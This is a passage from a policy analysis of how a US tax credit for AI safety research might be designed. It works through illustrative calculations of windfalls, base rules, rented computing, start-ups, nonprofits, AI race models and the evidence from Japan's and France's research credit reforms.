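Most of the money from an AI safety credit would probably go to a few frontier labs, which have large safety teams and computing bills. They were funding safety research before anyone proposed a credit, so some of the money would be a windfall. How much depends on what the labs would spend without the credit, which outsiders know very little about.

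The calculations in this section are illustrative. They leave out the loss of deductions and assume that a lab owes enough tax to use its credit at once.

### What is known about labs' safety spending

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gives the most detailed recent picture of a frontier lab's costs. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists the main costs for the first half of the year: $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for staff, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Safety research uses both staff and computing, so these totals don't show how much Anthropic spends on it.

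The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, they show $34 billion in costs, nearly half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest computing supplier. Google DeepMind's costs are harder to study because they are included in Alphabet's.

Outside estimates of safety spending are too rough to show what a credit would cost. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, for example, put capability spending at tens to hundreds of times safety spending. If 1 percent of Anthropic's staff and computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to safety research, the total would be $121 million, and a 25 percent volume-based credit would pay about $30 million for those six months. At 5 percent, the credit would pay about $151 million. Nobody outside the company can say which percentage is closer to the actual share, or whether either is close.

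If a lab published its safety budget, Congress would have to check what the figure included before using it as a base. The total might cover office costs, a policy team's work, or purchased computers, none of which would normally count under Section 41. Two labs doing the same research could also report very different totals, because each would decide for itself whether to include work such as post-training.

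Public promises are an even worse guide. Arbel reports that OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of its computing power in 2023, but the team received only 1 to 2 percent. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added more. But this would explain the whole gap only if OpenAI's computing power had grown at least tenfold in the short time the team existed.

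If Congress had set the base at the promised 20 percent, OpenAI would have had to increase the team's computing at least tenfold before earning any credit on it. Using the actual amount would have been accurate, but officials would have had to get that figure from OpenAI, which would have earned a larger credit by underreporting it.

### Why fast growth defeats a rolling base

Frontier labs are growing so fast that a rolling base does little to limit windfalls. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company's computing costs nearly quadrupled in a year, from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Safety spending may have grown more slowly, but even if it only doubled each year, a base calculated from the previous three years would be far below current spending.

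Under the alternative simplified credit (ASC), a lab that doubles its spending every year collects about 12 percent of it, although its marginal effective rate is only 7.6 percent. The same problem affects every rolling base. Suppose the base is a weighted sum of past spending, with weight w₁ on last year, w₂ on the year before, and so on. If c is the credit rate, g is the yearly growth of the lab's spending and r is the interest rate, then:

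Average rate = c × [1 − w₁/(1+g) − w₂/(1+g)² − …]

Marginal effective rate = c × [1 − w₁/(1+r) − w₂/(1+r)² − …]

The two formulas are identical except that the first uses the growth rate of spending where the second uses the interest rate. The average rate is therefore higher than the marginal effective rate whenever spending grows faster than the interest rate, as long as the lab's spending stays above its base.

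A stricter rolling base makes this worse for a fast-growing lab. In the table, two labs each spend $200 million on safety research this year. One has doubled its spending every year, and the other has raised it by 2 percent a year. The statutory rates are set so that every design gives both labs a marginal effective rate of 5 percent, assuming a 5 percent interest rate.

| Base | Statutory rate | Credit for the doubling lab | Credit for the slow-growing lab |
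|---|---|---|---|
| None (volume-based) | 5% | $10m | $10m |
| Half of three-year average | 9.2% | $15.6m | $9.5m |
| Three-year average | 54% | $76.8m | $4.2m |
| Previous year | 105% | $105m | $4.1m |
| Fixed: spending three years ago | 5% | $8.8m | $0.6m |

The stricter rolling bases save money on the slow-growing lab, as their designers intended. But they reduce the doubling lab's incentive much more than they reduce the cost of its credit, so Congress has to set the rate absurdly high to restore the incentive. For a lab growing that fast, a volume-based credit costs less than a credit with any of these rolling bases.

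A fixed base is cheaper still, but it saves only $1.2 million of the $10 million for the doubling lab, which spent only $25 million three years ago.

The effect on windfalls is large. Suppose Congress introduces a credit with the ASC formula in the year the doubling lab spends $200 million, and the lab does 1 percent more research for each 1 percent fall in cost. Without the credit, the lab would have spent about $186 million. The credit costs $23.9 million, of which about $22 million is a windfall. It produces $14 million of extra research, for an additionality ratio of about 0.59. A volume-based credit of 7.6 percent would produce the same extra research for $15.3 million, a ratio of 0.93.

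A rolling base recovers some of the money later. If the lab stopped growing at $200 million, the ASC formula would soon cost $14 million a year, which is $1.3 million less than the volume-based credit. But the Treasury would need about 21 years at that spending level to recover the extra cost of the early years, counting interest, and ARI's proposed credit would expire after ten.

### How rented computing changes the sums

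Whether computing counts as qualifying spending could matter more than the choice of base. Suppose a safety project spends $30 million on wages and $70 million on rented computing. A 10 percent volume-based credit pays $10 million if the computing counts and $3 million if it doesn't.

The research credit originally covered payments to rent computers and other equipment, but Congress limited the rental rule to computers in 1986. According to The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*, Congress kept computers because they were then large and expensive, and it wanted to help small businesses that couldn't afford them.

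A 1989 Treasury regulation requires that someone else own and operate the computer, that it be off the company's premises, and that the company not be its "primary user". The Tax Adviser points out that Treasury has never defined "primary user". If the term means a company that uses the computer more than half of the time, a company that rents computing on demand may be unable to tell whether it qualifies.

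The answer also depends on what counts as the computer. A lab training a model for a month may be the only user of thousands of chips but a minor user of the cloud provider's whole network. The lab fails the test if each chip counts as a computer and passes if the whole network does.

In June 2026, OpenAI asked Treasury to modernize the rule. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supports the request, arguing that a company may need computers reserved for its own use for security and performance. It proposes that Treasury presume a company is buying a service if the provider owns, operates and maintains the equipment, keeps it off the company's premises, and bears the risks of ownership. Officials could still deny the credit if, for example, the company bore the loss when the hardware fell in value.

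This would be a sensible test of who really owns a computer, but it would still favor labs that rent computers over labs that buy them. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic is starting to buy chips for some data centers that other companies operate. The cost of those chips probably wouldn't count under the current rule or the proposed one.

OpenAI has requested a change to the general research credit, which would also subsidize research that makes models more powerful. A company using the ASC with steady spending would eventually get $70 million a year in credits for each additional $1 billion a year of qualifying computing. Much of that would be a windfall, because labs were already renting the computers.

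Changing the rule on computing after a safety credit had begun could create another windfall. Suppose the lab with the $100 million project gets a 25 percent credit on spending above its three-year average. Its computing doesn't count at first, so its base is $30 million. If computing later counts, the lab collects $17.5 million in the first year for the same research, unless it must also add computing to its base years.

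Labs could also increase their claims by assigning more expensive computing to safety research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which cost significantly more than similar computing under its long-term contracts. If short-term computing cost twice as much, a lab could move a $50 million safety job onto it, move product work onto the cheaper machines, and claim $100 million. Its total bill would stay the same, but a 25 percent volume-based credit would rise by $12.5 million. The credit could prevent this by requiring each lab to value its safety computing at the average price it paid for similar machines.

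### Does a credit change where the next dollar goes?

Frontier labs have plenty of money to spend on safety. Tully reports that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. A tax credit of a few million dollars would make little difference to what Anthropic could afford.

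Arbel argues that it doesn't matter whether labs can already afford safety research, because the credit is meant to change how they allocate the money they have. He adds that labs do so little safety research now that a subsidy could make a real difference.

The allocation argument holds only if the lab passes the credit on to its research budget. A rich company still compares the costs and benefits of its projects, so making one kind of research cheaper can change its choices. But if the tax department collects the money months later and the research director's budget stays the same, the director has no new reason to choose safety research.

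The low starting level is a weaker argument. If a lab would spend $40 million on safety without a credit and increases its research in proportion to the fall in cost, a 25 percent volume-based credit produces $10 million of extra research and costs $12.5 million. If the lab would spend $400 million, both figures are ten times as large, so the additionality ratio is still 0.8. A low starting level improves the ratio only if labs with small safety programs respond more strongly to the credit. They might, because they may have left many good projects undone, but their programs may also be small because they care less about safety.

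A credit can also be worth less than its stated rate suggests when computing is scarce. Franzen notes that Anthropic has sometimes wanted more computing than cloud providers would supply, so using computing for safety may mean giving up other work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. If a lab could earn that much from one more dollar of computing used to serve customers, a 25-cent credit would offset only about 12 percent of the revenue the lab gave up by using that computing for safety. This comparison is rough because average revenue isn't the profit from one more dollar of computing, but the credit would clearly cover only part of what the lab gave up.

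The allocation argument fails when something other than price decides how much safety research a lab does. If a law requires certain tests before a model's release, a lab that wants to release the model will do them with or without a credit. The same could be true of a lab's own rules. Rijo reports that Anthropic's safety policy adds requirements if AI greatly accelerates progress, as the policy defines it, and that Anthropic expects it may soon meet that definition. If Anthropic would follow its policy anyway, a credit for the required work would be a windfall.

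Congress could exclude legally required tests from the credit and still pay for research beyond them. It should be more careful about excluding work that labs have promised voluntarily. If labs lost the credit for work they had publicly promised, they would have a reason to promise less.

The effect of reputation is harder to assess. A lab might already have set its safety budget to reassure customers, attract employees or match a competitor. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Such a company may already fund much of the work a credit would reward. But OpenAI's pledge suggests that reputation can influence what a lab announces more than what it does, so a credit for actual spending could still help.

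A credit's effect could also spread through competition. If the credit led one lab to expand its safety program, competitors might expand theirs to keep up, producing more research than the credit would have produced at each lab separately. This depends on labs being able to see what their competitors are doing.

Some safety measures are expensive mainly because they slow a lab down, and a credit for wages and computing doesn't compensate a lab for falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't take other steps to slow development unless the whole industry does. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If delaying a new model by a week cost it 1 percent of one week's revenue, it would lose $13 million, more than the $10 million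 that a 25 percent credit would pay on $40 million of safety research.

The supply of researchers may be the hardest limit to overcome. Arbel says labs already compete fiercely for scarce talent. Suppose there are only 100 suitable safety researchers, each earning $1 million a year. With a 25 percent volume-based credit, labs could bid their pay up to $1.33 million and still pay $1 million each after the credit. Spending would rise by $33 million, the same amount the credit would cost, so the additionality ratio would be 1 even though the same 100 people would be doing the same amount of research.

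The supply of safety researchers is unlikely to be completely fixed. Higher pay would attract people into the field over time, and a lab could move engineers from capability research to safety, which is the change Arbel wants. If AI systems take over more of the research, computing may become a bigger constraint than staff. A credit that excluded most rented computing would then fail to cover much of the work it was meant to encourage.

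Arbel is right that a rich lab can respond to a credit, but it may not respond strongly. Studies of ordinary research credits generally find that large companies respond less than smaller ones. The allocation argument is most convincing for exploratory projects that a lab narrowly rejected, and least convincing for the teams and tests it already funds.

### Caps and lower rates for large labs

Legislators could reduce payments to large labs with a cap or a lower rate, but the two save money in different ways. Suppose one large lab would spend $400 million on safety without a credit, and increases that spending in proportion to the fall in its cost.

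| Rule for the large lab | Extra research | Credit paid | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on all spending | $100m | $125m | 0.80 |
| 25% on the first $40m only | $0 | $10m | 0 |
| 25% on the first $40m, 5% above that | $20m | $29m | 0.69 |
| 5% on all spending | $20m | $21m | 0.95 |
| 25% above a base of $300m | $100m | $50m | 2.00 |

The cap saves the most money, but it gives this lab no incentive to do more safety research, so Congress could get the same result at no cost by excluding the lab from the credit.

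Adding a 5 percent rate above the cap restores a small incentive, but the credit still pays its highest rate on research the lab would have done anyway. A single 5 percent rate for large labs produces the same extra research for $8 million less. The $300 million base does much better than either, but only because it is close to what the lab would have spent anyway.

To give large labs a lower rate, Congress would have to define "large". If it cut the rate from 25 to 5 percent as soon as a company's sales passed a threshold, a lab at the threshold spending $40 million on safety would lose $8 million of credit if its sales rose by one dollar. Congress could avoid this sudden loss by reducing the rate gradually as sales rose. The threshold would also have to apply to a whole corporate group, or a large company could claim the higher rate through a small subsidiary.

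Sales would be an imperfect basis for setting the credit rate of fast-growing labs. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the rate depended on average sales over several years, as the base of the regular credit does, a lab growing this fast could keep the higher rate well after it had become one of the largest claimants. Using the current year's sales would avoid the delay, but the lab wouldn't know its exact rate when it planned its research.

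Congress could instead limit the total cost of the credit and divide the money among claimants. If it set aside $50 million and labs claimed $200 million, each would receive a quarter of its claim, and a 25 percent credit would become 6.25 percent. The Treasury's cost would be certain, but a small lab's credit would depend on how much the largest labs claimed. A separate limit for large labs would prevent their claims from reducing small labs' credits, though the large labs would still collect most of their share for research they already planned.

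## How each design treats new entrants and late starters

A new lab has no past spending from which to calculate a base. A volume-based credit doesn't use a base, but for an incremental credit Congress has to set one, and the right figure isn't necessarily zero. If investors would have given a new lab a $100 million safety budget without the credit, the ideal base is $100 million.

The calculations in this section are illustrative and leave out the loss of deductions.

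### What Section 41 does about a missing history

Under the regular credit, a company that lacked either research or sales in most of the years from 1984 to 1988 counts as a start-up, including every AI lab founded since. The Internal Revenue Code gives a start-up a fixed-base percentage of 3 percent for its first five years of qualifying research, then phases in the company's own ratio of qualified research expenses (QREs) to sales. The table shows a start-up with $1 billion of sales and $120 million of QREs every year, a ratio of 12 percent.

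| Research year | Rule for the fixed-base percentage | Percentage | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 percent | 3% | $12m |
| 6 | One sixth of the ratio in years 4 and 5 | 2% | $12m |
| 7 | One third of the ratio in years 5 and 6 | 4% | $12m |
| 8 | Half of the ratio in years 5 to 7 | 6% | $12m |
| 9 | Two thirds of the ratio in years 5 to 8 | 8% | $8m |
| 10 | Five sixths of the ratio in years 5 to 9 | 10% | $4m |
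| 11 onwards | The ratio in any five of years 5 to 10 | 12% | $0 |

Until year 8, the minimum base of half of current QREs keeps the credit at 10 percent of QREs. The credit then falls to zero, as an incremental credit should for a company whose research never changes. But research in years 4 to 10 raises the later percentages, so the company has a reason to do less research in those years. It can limit this effect by leaving its most research-intensive year out of the five used to set its permanent percentage.

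The phase-in would make little difference to many frontier labs, because they probably spend enough on research, relative to their sales, to stay at the minimum base and collect 10 percent. A lab in its first year gets the same rate, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Base amount for taxable years beginning on or after January 3, 2001* sets the lab's average sales at zero. The formula then gives a base of zero, and the minimum raises it to half of QREs. According to The Tax Adviser, the rules for new companies support letting a company with no sales claim the credit.

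A safety credit with this kind of base would need a different percentage, because safety is only a small part of a lab's research. At 3 percent, a lab with average sales of $10 billion would have a base of $300 million and earn no credit on $100 million of safety research. A new lab with the same safety budget and no sales would earn a credit of $10 million.

The alternative simplified credit (ASC) does not depend on sales, and it pays a company without a full three-year research history 6 percent of its current qualified research expenses (QREs). The Congressional Research Service says this rate is for companies with no QREs "in any of the three preceding tax years", which could mean that all three years must lack QREs. The Internal Revenue Code says "any one of", so one year without QREs is enough. A new lab therefore gets 6 percent for its first three years, and an older lab that stops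 its research for one year gets 6 percent for the next three.

This rule can discourage a new lab from expanding. An extra dollar of research spending in the lab's third year earns 6 cents of credit but raises the base in years 4, 5 and 6, which reduces later credits by 7 cents in total. At 5 percent interest, the marginal effective rate is about 4.0 percent for spending in the first year, 1.9 percent in the second and −0.4 percent in the third.

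The rule also rewards token research. A lab that had spent just $10,000 on qualifying research in each of the previous three years would get almost $14 million on $100 million of QREs, instead of $6 million. A new lab without that history would do better to claim the regular credit, which pays $10 million, and switch to the ASC later if that became worthwhile. Switching back would require the IRS's consent.

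H.R. 4933, a House bill from August 2025, would raise the ASC rate for small businesses from 14 to 20 percent. According to Congress Docket, it would also give them a credit of 20 percent of all QREs in their first research year. In other years when their research history has a gap, they could choose between a credit of 10 percent of QREs and one based on an average that leaves out the years without research. The bill defines a small business by its sales, not its research spending, so a new lab with $100 million of QREs and almost no sales could qualify. Its first-year ASC would then rise from $6 million to $20 million.

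### Three labs with the same safety budget

Suppose three labs each spend $100 million on safety research this year. The steady lab has spent $100 million a year for a long time, the late starter spent $10 million a year until now, and the new lab has just opened.

| Design | Steady lab | Late starter | New lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume-based credit, 10 percent | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| ASC formula | $7m | $13.3m | $6m |
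| Incremental credit, 25 percent, previous-year base | $0 | $22.5m | $25m |
| Previous-year gate, 25 percent | $0 | $25m | $25m |

The late starter did a tenth as much safety research as the steady lab in every earlier year, yet every design that uses past spending gives it a larger credit. Under the ASC formula, the difference shrinks as the late starter's base rises to match the steady lab's. The late starter receives $33.6 million over the first three years, compared with $21 million for the steady lab, and after that they receive the same amount. With a previous-year base, the late starter receives $22.5 million once. If the base were fixed at last year's spending, it would receive $22.5 million every year, or $225 million over ten years. The steady lab gets nothing with either base.

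Under the gate, one more dollar of spending would bring the steady lab $25 million.

The ASC formula creates a separate problem by giving the new lab the smallest credit. If the formula treated the missing years as years of zero spending, the new lab would get $14 million, more than either of the others. The 6 percent rate prevents that but is too low, since even a lab that never increases its research gets 7 percent. Under Section 41, the new lab can avoid the low rate by choosing the regular credit, but it would lose that option if Congress wrote a safety credit with only the ASC formula.

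### Whether it matters that neglect pays

Supporters of incremental credits can answer that a credit is meant to change what labs do, not to reward merit. The steady lab already funds its $100 million of research, so a credit for that work would be a windfall. With a fixed base of $100 million, the steady lab receives no money this year, but it has the same incentive as the late starter because either lab would earn 25 cents on its next dollar of safety research.

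This is a good answer if the late starter expanded because of the credit. But it may have expanded because its sales were growing, a scandal frightened its customers, or a new law required more testing. In those cases the $22.5 million is also a windfall, and Congress has paid it to the lab that did less safety research.

A lab that funded safety research before anyone subsidized it would see Congress pay its slower competitor. When researchers next identified a neglected problem, each lab would have a reason to wait for a credit before working on it. Early base years stop labs from holding back to exploit the current credit, but not from holding back before the next one. The size of this effect is hard to predict, but it would probably be small if Congress created only one safety credit, and larger if targeted credits became common.

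A two-rate credit would reduce the unfairness. If it paid 5 percent on all spending and another 20 percent on spending above last year's level, the steady lab would get $5 million, the late starter $23 million and the new lab $25 million.

A base that depends on a lab's current research would go further, because past spending would not affect it. Suppose each of the three labs spends $1.6 billion on research, including $100 million on safety, and the base is 5 percent of the total, or $80 million. A 25 percent credit then pays each lab $5 million. A specialist company that spent $100 million on safety research and nothing on other research would have a base of only $5 million and collect $23.75 million. This would be generous to new companies that work only on safety, though some of the money would go to companies that investors would have funded anyway.

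### Credits for labs without profits

A lab gets the full value of the amounts in the comparison only if it owes enough tax. The Section 41 credit is part of the general business credit, a group of credits that share one annual limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company can generally use these credits to offset its first $25,000 of regular tax and 75 percent of the rest. A lab with a $20 million tax bill could therefore use about $15 million of credits this year, while a lab with no tax bill could use none.

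An unused credit lasts for 20 years, but it loses value while the lab waits and doesn't help pay researchers in the meantime. A $10 million credit used ten years from now is worth about $6.1 million today at 5 percent interest. At 15 percent, which may be closer to what investors demand from a risky start-up, it is worth about $2.5 million. If the start-up fails before it makes a profit, the credit is worth nothing.

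Larger companies often buy start-ups, and the change of ownership limits how quickly the buyer can use the start-up's old credits. The yearly limit depends on the value of the start-up's shares and an official interest rate. If a buyer paid $200 million and the rate was 4 percent, it could use credits only against the tax on $8 million of income, or about $1.7 million a year. It could use even less if it also claimed the start-up's old losses. According to Congress Docket's summary of the bill, the American Innovation Act of 2026 would exempt credits earned in a company's start-up years from this limit.

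Section 41 offers some start-ups quicker relief by letting them use the credit against the payroll taxes they owe as employers. The maximum was originally $250,000 a year. The Internal Revenue Code adds a second $250,000 for tax years beginning after 2022, and the IRS's *Qualified small business payroll tax credit for increasing research activities* confirms that the current maximum is $500,000. Rao and Simcoe mistakenly write that Congress increased the maximum to $250,000 in 2022.

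To qualify, a company must have sales below $5 million this year and no sales before the five-year period that ends this year. It can use the option in at most five tax years, so the total can't exceed $2.5 million. If a company does research in 2026 and files its tax return in April 2027, it can't start reducing its payroll taxes until July 2027.

This could help a small research company, but it would do little for the new lab in the comparison. At a credit rate of 10 percent, $5 million of research uses up the whole $500,000. If the lab used the remaining $9.5 million of its credit eight years later, its $10 million credit would be worth about $4.9 million today, discounted at 10 percent a year. The steady lab would get the full $10 million now if it owed enough tax. A volume-based credit therefore gives both labs the same nominal credit, but the new lab's is worth about half as much.

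The American Innovation and Jobs Act would raise the payroll limit to $750,000 over ten years and the sales limit to $15 million, according to a senator's press release on Capitol Releases. These changes would be too small to matter much to a lab with a $100 million research budget.

A refundable credit would solve the problem more directly, because the government would pay the lab in cash any part of the credit that exceeded its tax bill. A transferable credit would let the lab sell it to a profitable company. If the buyer paid $9.2 million for a $10 million credit, the lab would get its money quickly, but the buyer would keep $800,000 that the Treasury had meant for safety research. A refundable credit avoids this loss, but it also makes relabelling more attractive to companies without profits, since a false claim would bring them cash now rather than a tax saving they might never use.

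Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers that make losses. This would matter to frontier labs as well as new ones, since large labs can also lose money. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. A fully refundable credit would therefore speed up payments to the largest claimants, including payments for research they already fund. Congress could avoid much of this cost by capping refunds at a few million dollars per company. The cap would also direct a larger share of refunds to small companies, which tend to respond more strongly to research credits.

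The Congressional Research Service also lists removing the general business credit limit among its options for start-ups and companies with losses. This would help a company whose tax bill is too small for it to use all its credits, but not one that owes no tax.

### Nonprofits and research under contract

A nonprofit research group normally pays no income tax, so it cannot use an ordinary credit. The Internal Revenue Code also bars tax-exempt organizations from the payroll option. Under Section 41, a nonprofit can benefit only indirectly, when a company pays it to do research and claims a credit for the payment.

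The company can usually count only 65 percent of such a payment. The share rises to 75 percent if the money goes to a tax-exempt scientific research consortium that does the work for at least two unrelated companies. The table applies these shares to a 25 percent volume-based safety credit.

| Who does $1 million of safety research | Share that counts | Credit for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own staff | 100% | $250,000 |
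| A qualifying research consortium | 75% | $187,500 |
| Another outside organization | 65% | $162,500 |

Section 41 counts 100 percent of some payments to universities, federal laboratories and businesses with up to 500 employees, but only for energy research.

Counting less than the full price of a contract makes some sense, because the price may include rent and profit, which a lab can't claim for its own research. But the lower share would make an outside group's safety research 8.75 cents per dollar more expensive than the lab's own, even though the outside group may be more willing to publish findings that embarrass the lab. Congress could remove the difference by extending the 100 percent rule from energy to AI safety.

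Section 41 otherwise uses bases, but it includes a volume-based credit for one field, energy research. A company gets a credit for 20 percent of everything it gives to an energy research consortium, with no base. The consortium needs at least five unrelated contributors, and none of them can provide more than half of the money. A similar credit for AI safety would pay $200,000 on a $1 million contribution, whether the contributor was new or old. The consortium could publish results that all of its members needed. But the energy credit isn't widely used, so it is not evidence that companies would respond.

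A for-profit safety start-up can't claim the Section 41 credit for research to the extent that somebody else funds it through a grant or contract. If it spends $10 million on research and $6 million of that comes from grants, it can claim a credit on only $4 million. Money from investors who buy shares doesn't reduce the credit. A start-up that isn't yet in business can count its own research if it mainly intends to use the results in a future business, but not research it pays others to do.

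### Whether more competitors make AI safer

Helping new companies do safety research is less obviously good if they also compete to build the most capable AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

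In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources reduce the risk of catastrophe if the number of companies is below a critical level, but increase it above that level, where companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda as favoring policies that limit the number of competitors and then support them. By this reasoning, a windfall, which a lab can spend as it likes, could improve safety in an industry with few labs and reduce it in a crowded one. Nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below the critical level.

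*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, as long as adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. If each lab instead adds its own danger, the labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Gan's model also suggests a limit to what a safety credit could achieve. It assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if three labs race while using 5 percent of their computing for safety. Raising the safety share to 25 percent at every lab cuts the chance to 53.6 percent, while a common rule on the pace of research cuts it to 4.1 percent. These figures describe a scenario and don't estimate the real danger. A credit is very unlikely to increase safety research fivefold, so in this model it would be a poor substitute for an agreement to slow down.

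Which company receives a subsidy can also affect safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study competitors that buy computing and use it for either safety or performance. A very large subsidy to one developer makes AI safer, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. A moderate subsidy can make AI less safe. If better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, helping a weaker developer catch up encourages both developers to skimp on safety.

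A late starter may have neglected safety because it thought safety was easy. Jensen and colleagues find that if two developers disagree enough about the difficulty of safety, it is better to subsidize the one that thinks it is harder. This counts against subsidizing such a late starter, but it holds only if the winner of the race is the only developer that can cause a disaster. When the disagreement is smaller, subsidizing the less worried developer is sometimes better.

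These results are weak evidence about a safety credit. The subsidy in the model makes computing cheaper for any purpose, so it resembles a credit that labs can easily exploit by relabelling other work as safety research. A credit that reached only safety research should do better, but Jensen and colleagues didn't test one. They also checked their claims by computer at selected values instead of proving them, and companies in their model can't enter or leave the race.

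All three models concern companies that compete to build advanced AI. A start-up that only tests other companies' systems, or studies how those systems work, adds safety research without adding a competitor. But Haykel describes ARI's credit as one for developers of frontier models, so a new frontier lab could claim it while a specialist safety company apparently could not. If the models are even roughly right, Congress should open the credit to specialist companies and be more cautious about offering cash refunds to new frontier labs.

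## What studies of existing credits found

Japan in 2003 and France in 2008 replaced tax credits for increases in research spending with credits for all research spending. These changes provide the most direct evidence for comparing the two designs, although both governments changed other rules at the same time. The other evidence comes from comparisons across countries and from studies of how strongly companies respond to research credits in general. All of this evidence concerns ordinary research, so applying it to AI safety requires inference.

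### Japan's reform of 2003

Until 2003, a Japanese company earned a tax credit of 15 percent of its research spending above a base, which was its average for the three highest of the previous five years. It qualified only if it also spent more than in either of the previous two years. The new credit was 10 to 12 percent of all research spending, with higher rates for companies that spent a larger share of their sales on research.

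Kasahara, Shimotsu and Suzuki (2013), in *Does an R&D Tax Credit Affect R&D Expenditure?*, studied large manufacturers from 2000 to 2003, a sample that Rao and Simcoe put at 3,400 companies. The reform helped some companies much more than others, so the researchers could compare them. Companies with no earlier research were already eligible for an average credit of 6.7 percent of their spending in 2002, and gained only 0.5 percentage points. For companies with more than three years of earlier research, the average rose from 0.7 percent to 6.9 percent.

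The researchers estimate that total research in 2003 would have been 3.0 to 3.4 percent lower under the old credit. They also cite tax data showing that the new credit cost 6 to 11 times as much as the old one. For an established company, the credit rose by about 6 percent of research spending. That is roughly twice the estimated rise in research, which suggests an additionality ratio of about 0.5. This illustrative calculation is rough because the 6 percent is a simple average, which gives small research budgets as much weight as large ones.

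An earlier study by Onishi and Nagata, which Kasahara and colleagues review, found an even smaller effect. Among 485 companies, research spending rose by 1.2 percent at those using the new credit and fell by 0.9 percent at the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Kasahara and colleagues give a reason to expect a weak response to the reform. In their model, a company already above its base earned 15 percent on its next yen of research under the old credit, so the reform gave it no new incentive. But the model leaves out the effect of research on later bases. At a steadily growing company, extra research entered the base for three years, which cut the marginal effective rate to only about 1.4 percent at 5 percent interest. Japan therefore replaced a cheap credit that gave companies almost no incentive with an expensive one that gave them a real incentive, so the reform can't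 be used to compare a volume-based credit with a well-designed incremental one.

Some of the extra research came from companies that were short of cash. The credit had a larger effect at companies with heavy debts, but only among those with relatively few fixed assets to offer as security for a loan. At companies without debts, the researchers found no statistically significant effect in most of their tests. A volume-based credit pays more money, so it can help a company that has trouble borrowing.

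Japan also raised the limit on the credit from 12 to 20 percent of a company's corporate tax and let companies carry some unused credit into the next year. Kasahara and colleagues estimate that removing the limit would have raised research spending by another 3.1 to 3.9 percent, about as much as the whole reform did. The economy was also recovering. The share of profitable companies in the sample rose from 78 percent in 2000 to 91 percent in 2003, so more of them could use a credit of any kind.

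### France's reform of 2008

France introduced an incremental credit in 1983, added a volume-based part with its own rate in 2004, and dropped the incremental part in 2008. Since then, a company has earned 30 percent on its first €100 million of research spending and 5 percent on the rest. *Évaluation du crédit d'impôt recherche* (2021), by CNEPI, the national commission that evaluates French innovation policy, points out that the €100 million threshold applies to each company separately. A corporate group can therefore earn 30 percent on more of its research by spreading it across subsidiaries.

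The reform was expensive. The credit's annual cost rose from €1.8 billion in 2007 to €6.8 billion in 2018, and the number of companies declaring research for it rose from 9,886 to 26,358.

Mulkay and Mairesse's 2013 study is often cited for the effect of this reform, but its data end in 2007, so it can only predict the effect from how companies behaved under the earlier credits. Rao and Simcoe's summary of the study lists a sample of 2,782 companies, a user-cost elasticity of 0.4 and an additionality ratio of 0.7.

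Later studies, which could observe what companies did after the reform, were more favorable. CNEPI reports that companies already claiming the credit before 2008 raised their research spending by about as much as the extra credit they received. DG Trésor's *Assessment of the 2008 Reform of the Research Tax Credit* (2021) puts the gain at 0.5 points of GDP after 15 years, a projection from the French Treasury's model of the economy.

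IPP (2021), a study by a Paris research institute, followed companies that first claimed the credit between 2004 and 2007 and used the 2008 increase to estimate its effect. According to CNEPI, the number of engineers at these companies rose by 2 percent on average. Their total payroll also rose, so the money didn't go only to research staff.

CNEPI found positive effects at small and medium-sized companies and no significant effect at larger ones, yet 50 large companies receive nearly half of the credit. This raises doubt about applying a ratio of one to all earlier claimants. A real effect at large companies may be hard to detect because there are so few of them, but the ratio may also describe smaller companies better than those 50.

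The companies that joined after 2008 are even harder to assess. They grew well, but they were generally young companies that might have grown anyway, and CNEPI could not attribute their growth to the credit. IPP found that sales rise very sharply in the year a company claims, so a researcher who simply compares claimants with other companies could mistake existing growth for an effect of the credit. The reform also coincided with the financial crisis, and French industry was shrinking throughout the period (CNEPI 2019).

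The most recent assessment, *Une recherche à temps partiel* (Courtioux and Métivier, 2026), is less favorable. It estimates that the credit costs about €7.6 billion a year and argues that it has encouraged part-time research. French companies employ more and more researchers, who spend less and less of their working time on research. Companies that began claiming the credit after 2008 account for most of this change, and some of them have relabeled other work as research.

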